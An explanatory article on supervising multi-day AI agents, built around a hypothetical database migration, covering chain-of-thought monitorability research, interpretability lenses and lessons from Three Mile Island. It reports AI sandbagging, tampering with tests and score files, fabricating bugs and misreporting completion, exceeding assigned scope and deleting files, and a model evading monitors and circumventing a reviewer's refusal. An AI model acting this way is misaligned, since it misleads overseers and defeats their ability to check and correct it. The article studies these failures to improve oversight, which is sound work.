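# Human oversight of long-running AI agents whose internal state cannot be directly inspected

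## Long-running agents and the supervisor's task

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. A long-running agent works on one task for hours or days with little human input. In human oversight, the people responsible for an agent set its task, follow its progress, correct or stop it when something goes wrong, and judge the result. The person responsible for the agent's conduct at a given time is its supervisor.

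Work that runs for days raises problems that nuclear power stations, airlines, hospitals and chemical plants have faced for decades. It continues overnight, so supervisors take turns. Nobody can monitor all of it, and whoever is on duty is responsible for a situation that began before their shift. AI agents add another difficulty because nobody can reliably determine their goals by inspecting their internal state. How well these industries' methods apply to AI agents depends on how much the methods rely on such inspection.

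### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that continues the text it is given. By itself, the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls the model a "stateless inference engine" and uses the word "agent" only for a system that embeds such a model in a continuing loop. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions, and records what it does.

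In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the record of the work so far. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a database query. If the permissions allow the request, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes the cycle for coding work as planning, editing code, running tests, observing the results, repairing failures, updating the notes and repeating. Many models also produce working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. The whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results on one task is called the agent's trajectory.

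Foster contrasts agents with earlier software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. An engineer can write a script for the job, and a colleague can read every instruction before it runs. An agent doing the same job composes its queries as it goes, based on the goal and what it has found so far, so no complete list of steps exists beforehand. A reviewer can still check in advance the tools, permissions and computing power within which, as Foster notes, any agent remains.

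Everything the model takes into account must also fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A task of several days overflows that window. The common remedy is compaction, which replaces the older text with a shorter summary. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes agents at Cursor, a code-editor company, that summarise automatically when they reach the limit and frequently rewrite a file of working notes. The harness can keep the full log on disk. At hour 50 the log still contains an instruction from hour 2, but the text the model works from may contain only a paraphrase of it, or nothing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs until it trained them to do so.

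### How long agents run

Most agent work is still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The data end in early 2026 and cover interactive sessions with one company's product, so they provide little evidence about unattended runs.

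The evidence for long autonomous runs consists of demonstrations and companies' own accounts. An OpenAI developer gave Codex an empty project and asked it to build a design tool, and it ran continuously for about 25 hours and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Lin's system at Cursor, which peaked at several hundred agents in most runs, worked on a web browser for a week without human intervention, and Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments that last weeks. *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an article in Digiday, quotes an executive at the advertising group as saying that its coding agents have worked for 36 to 48 hours "and not making mistakes", but he offers no independent check of this claim. OpenAI describes work that unfolds over hours, days or even weeks, and it paused internal access to one long-running model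 after the model took unwanted actions. There are fewer examples outside programming, though Osmani's *Long-running Agents* recalls that a Claude model ran a vending business in an office for a month and failed in instructive ways.

Agents have therefore run for several days at a time, but nobody has published how common such runs are or how many attempts fail for each one that a company describes. The amount of work in these runs is easier to establish. The Codex run produced a line of code every three seconds on average for 25 hours, and a reviewer would have had to read and judge the code at that pace to keep up. The Cursor system made 10 million tool calls in a week, an average of more than 16 per second.

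Running time is easy to confuse with the time horizon, the best-known measure of agent ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in hours of human work, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this figure is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working at four times human speed would finish an eight-hour task in two hours. METR also calls values above 16 hours unreliable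 with its current tasks. OpenAI's internal figures use human time too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 35% of research assignments of four to eight human hours without intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

A supervisor needs to know both how long an agent will run, which determines how many shifts to staff, and how difficult its task is, which affects how likely it is to fail. A long run isn't necessarily difficult. Copying a large database takes many hours because there is a lot of data, and METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may be much more or less likely to succeed at a particular one. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes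 and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor can't tell from the average which kind of task the agent is working on.

### What "cannot be directly inspected" means

A supervisor can read the model's input and output text, every tool call and every file the agent changes. Between input and output, the model computes a very large set of numbers, its internal state, which determines what it produces next. Engineers who run the model on their own machines can record all of these numbers, but a company that rents the model over the internet usually receives only text. Even with a full record, engineers cannot reliably translate the numbers into the statements a supervisor needs, such as "the agent is treating the old tables as disposable" or "the agent assumes the copy is complete".

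A pressure gauge in a power station also gives only a number, but engineers know how that number relates to the pressure and can check one gauge against another. No accepted reference exists for checking a reading of a model's goals or beliefs. Researchers do extract partial signals from internal activity, so "cannot be directly inspected" means that the internal state cannot be read dependably. "Goal" can mean whatever in the model steers its behaviour over the run, without assuming that a model has goals in the way a person does.

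Companies delegate work to people whose minds nobody can read. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. A manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters, notice from her answer that she has misunderstood, and correct her. Training and shared working habits have already taught her much of what she needs to understand. An AI agent has no such professional upbringing, and correcting it in conversation does not guarantee that its underlying dispositions will change. The paper argues that supervisors of AI agents therefore lack the ordinary check on whether someone has understood. This argument is philosophical and leaves open how often an agent's answers actually mislead.

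### Supervisory control

Engineers called this kind of work supervisory control long before language models existed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, define it strictly as work in which people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and responding to the result. In a broader sense, the term also covers a computer that only turns commands into detailed actions or condenses data for display. An AI agent meets the strict definition. It acts on each tool result under what Sheridan and Hennessy call "blanket authorization", and its supervisor learns of most steps afterwards, if at all.

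One account divides the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience for next time. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, but applies lessons to planning only at long intervals. Sheridan's *Automation* lists a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis suffers most when the supervisor cannot inspect the agent's internal state. For example, a simple count can show that a new database does not match the old one, but the right response depends on the cause. A network fault leaves traces in the logs, but an agent may misread an instruction without leaving any.

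Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that the supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it. Ideally, they argued, the system should be designed to supply the information a decision needs and no more, present it in the clearest form, draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or set out their likely results. They also warned that supervisors act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real merits, and that a supervisor who doesn't trust the system may spend much time checking low-level functions. Baum and colleagues urge caution in applying this framework to other systems, because it was developed for physical systems with a clear ground truth. An operator can usually use instruments to check whether a valve is open or shut. Some facts about a database are similarly clear, such as the number of records, but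 there is no such clear fact about whether an agent is still working within the spirit of its instructions.

A person can enter this process at several points:

- **Approving each action.** The harness holds every tool call until a person allows it. Writers on oversight call this having a human in the loop.
- **Watching with the power to intervene.** The agent proceeds without asking, and a person follows the work and can interrupt it, which makes that person a human on the loop.
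- **Reviewing afterwards.** A person examines the trajectory and the results at a milestone or at the end, when the only remedy left is repair.

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the supervisor does more before the agent starts work. The supervisor writes down the rules, limits and values the agent is to act under, and the conditions under which the agent or a monitoring program must escalate a decision to a person. Baum and colleagues argue that stopping the agent at every action defeats the purpose of using one, while reviewing only overall patterns is too late to prevent harm that becomes visible only once it is complete. Anthropic reaches a related conclusion from usage data. Its experienced users shift from approving actions towards watching the agent and interrupting it, and the company argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without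 necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also concedes that its evidence comes overwhelmingly from software, where people can test a result before they release it.

A supervisor can review some steps afterward, and require prior approval for others or block them technically. If an agent writes a faulty conversion program and a review finds the fault an hour later, only an hour of work is lost. But a review can't restore a record after the agent has deleted the only copy, so that step needs prior approval or a technical block.

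### The 60-hour database move

The company with the customer records gives an agent 60 hours to move them to a new database. The old database stays in use during the move, so customers keep changing their addresses and placing orders, and the agent must copy those changes too. The new database must hold every record, with the same content as the old one, and pass the company's tests. Staff will then switch the website to the new database themselves.

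The agent may read the old database, read and write the new one, and write and run programs on a server set aside for the job. Its copying software has to leave markers in the old database to keep track of its progress, so the agent's account there can write as well as read. The server can reach the internet to download software. Two prohibitions stand in the instructions:

1. The agent must not delete or change any customer record in the old database.
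2. The agent must not send customer data to any system outside the company.

No technical barrier enforces either rule. Both depend on the agent's conduct and on the people and programs that watch it.

The run starts at 08:00 on Monday and ends at 20:00 on Wednesday. Supervisors work eight-hour shifts, so the run takes seven full shifts and a final four-hour one, with seven handoffs. A handoff is the transfer of responsibility for work in progress, along with the knowledge needed to continue it. A supervisor who works one shift is present for at most 8 of the 60 hours, or about 13% of the run.

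In hour 6, the agent might write a conversion rule that swaps day and month in some dates of birth. The number of records still matches, so nobody notices until hour 40. During the second night, the old database might run short of disk space, leading the agent to delete some tables that look like abandoned copies, one of which holds live records. Accidents of this kind have happened. Willison (2026) quotes a statement about a handful of reports in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model unexpectedly deleted files, most often when users had given it full access and run it without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

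The agent could break the second prohibition during ordinary troubleshooting. If a batch of records fails to load, it might upload a sample to an outside service that checks file formats. By then, compaction might have reduced both rules to a general remark about taking care with customer data. The people can lose information too. A supervisor might let the agent skip a failing test for one night, and two shifts later a colleague might read "tests passed" as meaning all of them. The agent may also report that the move is complete when it is not. Lin saw this in the Cursor project, where an early version frequently stopped and claimed success when it was far from it.

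## What an agent's reasoning, reports and internal activity reveal

The supervisor of the database move can learn about the agent from its reasoning trace (the text it writes before acting), its progress reports, and measurements of its internal activity, which pick up some of what the text leaves out. All three come from the same model, so one mistake can affect them all. If the agent wrongly assumes that every date of birth in the old database puts the day first, it will reason from that assumption in its trace and list the dates as converted in its report.

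### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model learns to write traces through reinforcement learning, in which developers set it many tasks and strengthen whatever led to high-scoring answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect these traces to be informative. First, the training doesn't penalise anything in the trace, so it doesn't push the model to tidy the trace up. Second, the training favours traces that lead to good answers, so they tend to contain the working the answer depends on.

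*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's summary, includes revealing examples of models' reasoning traces. Researchers told one model that they would not deploy it if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and it wrote in its trace, "So choose C to be wrong." A reviewer who saw only the output could mistake this for an ordinary wrong answer. Another model was given a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly. In its trace, it considered tampering with the timing function and called this "arguably cheating".

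In the database move, the agent's trace might describe some tables as abandoned copies that are safe to delete. This would appear before the deletion, while someone could still stop it. But an agent may mention a rule in its trace and still break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on simulated security exercises in which Astra could attack systems outside its assignment. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to provoke such attacks, Astra considered what the assignment allowed in every trace but still often went beyond it.

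Reading a trace requires no extra model computation, since the model has already written it, but a customer may not receive the original. Guan and colleagues had to leave the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 models out of their comparison because the companies supplied only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary can omit the sentence that matters most. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that a bank with agents handling client applications could not practically store and process every reasoning step and tool call. For a single 60-hour run, the overseer's attention is a bigger constraint than storage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the material facing an overseer as dense, long and quickly generated, which is why companies use programs for most of the reading.

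### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace and other visible output. The observer in these tests is a monitor, a program that reviews an agent's output and is usually a language model itself. Guan and colleagues stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model being monitored. For example, a monitor that can't process French can't use an accurate trace written in French. They also distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether a trace accurately reflects the computation behind an answer. A trace can omit much of that computation and still show that the agent is about to delete something.

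To score a monitor, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer. OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, which use three ways of establishing it:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and measure how the model's answers shift. The monitor must detect the influence of the hint.
- **Process.** Experts list every known way to solve a problem, for example the theorems that any correct solution must use. When the model gets the answer right, the monitor must identify a path it could have taken.
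- **Outcome property.** The result itself settles the question. If a program passes the tests for an impossible task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor must find this out.

The score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The measure multiplies the two, so flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and flagging everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because if a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but scores zero on this measure.

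A monitor with a high score can still give a supervisor many false alarms. Suppose both rates are 99%, which gives a score of 0.98, and one run in 1,000 contains misconduct. Over 1,000 runs, the monitor would raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones.

Intervention tests need a further step, because a model may choose the hinted answer even without the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model choosing among four answers picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must therefore account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the matching answers. The measure is deliberately lenient where the true share is unknown, so a monitor that attributes 71% of the matching answers to the hint gets full marks for sensitivity. The true share in this example is 94%, so a monitor could get full marks while missing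 about a quarter of the influenced answers.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that received the reasoning trace did much better than those that received only actions and final answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. However, monitors rarely detected bias in a test of whether a model sides with the user in a personal dispute. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion about monitorability with a simpler method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model grade whether a person could follow a trace and whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.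 They proposed using this measure for ordinary traces, alongside tests in which a model tries to evade monitoring.

The company running the database move can affect how easy its agent is to monitor through its choice of model. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. This approach requires more computation and slightly reduces ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

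### What traces leave out

Since at least 2023, researchers have planted hints to test whether reasoning traces are faithful. In 2023 they still obtained the traces by asking a chat model to think step by step. *Lie to Me* (March 2026), which predates GPT-6 Astra, tested 12 reasoning models and checked whether their traces acknowledged a hint when it had influenced the answer. They did in 7,161 of 10,276 cases (69.7%), with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

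These percentages depend on the grading method. The main grader was a Claude Sonnet model. A second method raised the DeepSeek figure to 97.6% and lowered that of OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%. Under both methods, many traces give a plausible reason for an answer but omit what actually influenced it.

It is harder to know how far this applies to an agent. A model can pick up a hint to a multiple-choice question in a single step, without writing anything down. Planning how to free disk space without losing records takes several steps, and the model may need to write them out to work through them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so, and notes that existing tests don't separate the two and mostly use simple questions. The next round of training can remove the tendency, but the need lasts until the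 model can do the same work without writing it out.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can do more of its work than earlier models could without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. The system card reports results from OpenAI's monitorability suite, first run without any attempt to make Astra evade the monitor. At most trace lengths, monitors detected less from Astra's traces than from Sol's. They also did worse on Astra when given the complete record of traces, actions and results. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

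Most of the decline came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote longer traces, the gap mostly disappeared. It remained in a test with destructive actions and in one with medical cases. In the medical test, researchers added the patient's own diagnosis to the file. This shifted Astra's conclusions, but the reasoning in the trace looked independent of the diagnosis.

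OpenAI also measured controllability, the ability to follow an instruction about the trace itself, such as avoiding certain words. High controllability is a problem for oversight because a model that can shape its trace on request may also be able to hide things in it. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI had earlier published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, but two model generations later that reassurance had largely gone. When testers instructed Astra to escape detection, it sometimes succeeded, even against parts of OpenAI's own monitoring system. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

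OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that asked for evasion, and that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. However, the shorter, less informative reasoning traces appeared without any such request. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73, but OpenAI judged misconduct from the reasoning, so less revealing traces could explain part of the difference. Astra also did better in tests based directly on actions. After an automatic reviewer refused a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

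### Whether traces will stay useful

OpenAI believes that traces remain valuable and that developers should work to preserve them. It uses them to monitor Astra and has released test data and code so that other developers can report the same measurements. It has also said that it will not accept a further loss beyond some limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It predicts that within a year trace monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job it does now.

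The clearest danger is training that rewards a model for how its reasoning trace looks. If developers penalise every trace that mentions cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by mentioning cheating less, and developers cannot tell from the score which it has done. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained models with rewards based on their traces, and their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. Weaker pressures may have similar effects. A limit on length encourages a model to write less, and a larger model can do more computation for each word it writes.

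Developers are usually advised to leave traces out of the scoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure from scoring on Astra's traces, yet controllability rose during training, and the company does not yet know why. If OpenAI is right, developers can follow the advice and still lose monitorability.

A change of design could take the loss much further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who are alarmed by Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the rise in controllability, though it is still investigating the causes. The experts worry mainly about the precedent, because they expect other companies to extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps become completely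 opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

For now, a supervisor can treat an alarming sentence in a trace as a good reason to look closer, though some will prove harmless. In OpenAI's tests, a few honest runs looked suspicious because the model had tried a shortcut and then undone it. A clean trace is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and a very short one is hardly evidence at all. The move from Sol to Astra also shows that monitoring tested on one model may perform worse on its successor, so the company needs to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

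### Progress reports

The model writes a progress report the same way it writes any other text, from whatever its context window contains at the time, so the report is not a measurement, though it can look like one. The incoming supervisor can learn from a report on the database move what the agent was trying to do, which problems it met and what it plans next. Such a report takes seconds to produce and minutes to read, so in practice supervisors will rely on it more than on anything else the agent writes.

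An agent can make a false report honestly if the material it relies on is wrong. For example, compaction may shorten "tests passed, except the address test" to "tests passed", and the agent will repeat the shorter version. In other false reports, the agent claims work that its own record contradicts. OpenAI tests for this with coding tasks chosen to provoke it, so the results are weak evidence of how often models misreport in normal use. The tests count false statements about completed actions, available tools, checks and work supposedly still running. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. When researchers took away a search tool that the task needed, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Astra's reports have therefore become more honest, although its traces have become less informative.

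False claims of completion are also hard to catch from the trace. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because a tool had failed or essential information was missing, and checked whether the models admitted it. Monitors missed some of the false claims even when they had the full record, though they caught nearly all other misconduct in the same set of tests. The researchers attribute this to the fact that saying a task is finished takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to reason about it first.

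*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested how honestly a model summarizes its work, in a situation similar to a shift report. The researchers collected 27 long records in which an agent had searched for a software bug, found none, and then created one by editing the code. They placed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in each situation and asked for a brief progress summary, five times per record. A grader scored each summary from 0 (openly admits the fabrication) to 1 (explicitly presents the bug as real), and the average was 0.25. The researchers then trained the model to write a reflection on honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted its work to ask about them. The average fell to 0.07, even though the training included no progress summaries. Training can apparently improve reports, but this result covers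 only one small model and one kind of deception.

A supervisor can also question the agent. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", with the original work still in their context. This made misconduct easier to detect, but much of the benefit came from the trace the model wrote while preparing its reply, and the replies alone helped less. Questioning uses computation only when someone chooses to do it, so it suits handoffs and moments overnight when a supervisor has doubts about the work. However, a denial is weak evidence that the agent behaved well. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a few runs in which Astra had falsified data, and when the testers followed up, the model sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

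The supervisor of the database move should therefore ask for details that someone can check against evidence from outside the agent, such as the number of records copied, the query that counted them and the time it ran. A report that says only "Migration 80% complete" is too vague to check.

### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can measure a model's internal activity to avoid relying on what it writes. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. Researchers record these numbers while the model processes examples that people have labelled, such as true and false statements, and train the probe to separate the two groups. The probe can then score each step of a run. It can test only for distinctions that someone has prepared examples of, and it may respond to a feature that merely accompanied the label in those examples.

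Gurnee and colleagues published a more general method in July 2026, the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every position in the text. The lens estimates which words the numbers at an intermediate layer make the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

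Here h_ℓ stands for the numbers at layer ℓ, and h_final for those at the last layer, at the same or a later position in the text. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ would alter h_final. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 sample texts to remove the effect of any one context and keep the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. To get a ranked list of words, they multiply the current numbers at layer ℓ by J_ℓ and apply the model's own final step, which scores every word in its vocabulary.

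Some of these words appear nowhere in the text, but the model uses the concepts behind them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the reading, although Claude wrote only "8". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

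The researchers then applied the lens to records from a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the reading as the model typed the false values. In another, it failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and then "fake", before its text contained any word about deception, a warning that would be useful to a supervisor.

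The lens can't yet provide one dependably. The word-linked patterns it detects can carry a few dozen concepts at once, and over nine-tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside them. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model could hardly do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misconduct might bypass the patterns. The lens also detects only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it can't detect a concept like "the only copy of a live table".

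Single words are also ambiguous. During the database move, "fake" might mean that the agent is inventing a test result or loading made-up customers to try out the new system. The researchers could interpret the audit readings because they had the whole record and knew what the model had done. A supervisor at 3 a.m. would have to interpret such readings without that knowledge. The audit cases also don't show how often the same words turn up in ordinary work.

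A company that rents its model usually can't take these readings. One reading takes little computation, but a live system would have to repeat it across many layers and positions for 60 hours, and somebody would have to respond to the results. A related kind of check gives an idea of how much engineering could reduce this computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting forbidden model outputs once added 23% to computation. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what the light check flagged.

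OpenAI says it is still investigating alternatives to traces, including monitoring internal activity. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines can already experiment with the lens, because Anthropic has released code for it. The company would first have to record readings from many uneventful database moves to learn which worrying words appear when nothing is wrong.

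## Inferring hidden state from independent evidence

A supervisor who can't rely on an agent's account of its work can still measure the work's effects on databases, disks and the network. Nuclear reactor operators similarly can't look inside a running reactor, so they infer its condition from the pressures, temperatures, flows and radiation levels around it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators had most of the readings they needed and still misjudged the reactor's condition for more than two hours.

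### The accident at Three Mile Island

The plant's second reactor, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, heated water that pumps drove around a closed loop. High pressure kept the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, controlled that pressure, and a relief valve on top opened automatically if the pressure rose too high.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, and the loop could no longer shed heat as usual. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The fuel still produced about 6% of its earlier heat, so it needed cooling water. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of what the system held, escaped through the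 valve and a drain line.

A light on the control panel showed whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it, so the light went out when the power went off, even if the valve stayed open. When it went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Engineers had installed the light after the valve stuck open during start-up tests.

The operators also misjudged how much water covered the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel holding the fuel had no water-level gauge because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff relied on the level in the pressurizer instead. That worked until the falling pressure let the water in the reactor boil. Steam then pushed water out of the vessel and up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

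Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned in training to keep the system from filling completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Within minutes, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Investigators later concluded that letting the pumps run would have prevented the damage to the fuel, even with the valve stuck open.

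Several other signs contradicted the light. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe at about 200°F for some time, so the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. After 5:00 the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. More than 100 alarms had gone off early in the accident, and nobody connected these signs.

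At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. Frederick once credited the idea to a supervisor arriving for the next shift, though he also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water. Part of the core melted, although the NRC reports that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The misreadings continued into the afternoon, when hydrogen exploded inside the reactor building and the staff dismissed the pressure spike that appeared on a chart.

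Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake as this crew. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. That reactor was running at only 9% power and wasn't seriously damaged. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what the operators should have done.

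### What changed in control rooms

The NRC wrote in guidance after the accident that operators in an emergency have to process large amounts of data to work out whether the plant is safe. It therefore required a separate display of a small set of variables. Its review criteria (NRC, 1984) require the display to be close to the operators, run continuously and cover the critical safety functions, which keep a plant safe whatever has gone wrong. These include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping the coolant system intact and controlling radioactivity. The display lets operators check whether the core is being cooled even if they can't explain 100 alarms.

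Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures. Under the older, event-based procedures, operators first identified the accident and then followed the steps for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong steps. Under the new, symptom-based procedures, operators act on what they can measure. For example, water boils at a known temperature for any given pressure. The gap between that temperature and the water's actual temperature is called the subcooling margin. If the margin is too small, operators add emergency water, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something nobody has thought of. At Three Mile Island, the margin had disappeared within six minutes. The operators had instruments for both pressure and temperature, so they could have kept the fuel covered without knowing about the valve.

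The method depends on having one response that suits many causes. Adding water, for example, helps with most of the ways a reactor core can lose cooling. Operators still look for the cause, but they no longer have to find it before they act.

Other changes concerned the instruments themselves:

- **Results.** NRC guidance asks for instruments from which operators can determine whether safety systems are performing their intended functions. A signal that someone has switched a system on does not meet that standard.
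- **Range.** Several instruments went off the scale during the accident. The NRC later required pressure gauges in the containment building to read up to three times the design pressure for concrete buildings and four times for steel ones.
- **Testing.** The NRC (1986) cites an engineering code under which someone must observe valves with remote indicators at least once every two years, to confirm that the indicators are accurate.
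- **Missing readings.** One plant's operating limits give staff 48 hours to repair a failed position indicator on a relief valve. After that, they must close the backup valve.

Direct measurement of water level proved harder to agree on. The rules already called for instruments suited to accident conditions, but an NRC task force acknowledged, in recommendations that Miller reproduces, that the rules had not been read as requiring one that measured water level directly. In January 1982 the NRC was still trying to resolve disagreements about how much such a gauge would improve safety and how well it would fit with the other instruments.

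An additional indicator can be redundant. The BWR Owners' Group, which represents boiling-water reactor owners, argued that a separate position indicator for relief valves was expensive and had no identified safety benefit, because temperature sensors in the discharge pipes already showed whether the valves were open. The owners had an interest in this conclusion because they wanted to avoid the requirement to install one. The Three Mile Island accident only partly supports their argument, because the pipe temperature did reveal the open valve, but the operators had learned to discount it.

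### Five vital signs for the database move

An agent may report that it is "done" because it issued a command to copy records, whether or not the records arrived. Tool results can have the same weakness. A database that replies "request accepted" has received the command but may not have carried it out. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that verification has to compare the observed state of the world with the goal and its constraints, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. In the research they reviewed, the evidence that agents can act in more and more settings was more convincing than the evidence that anyone can independently verify the results.

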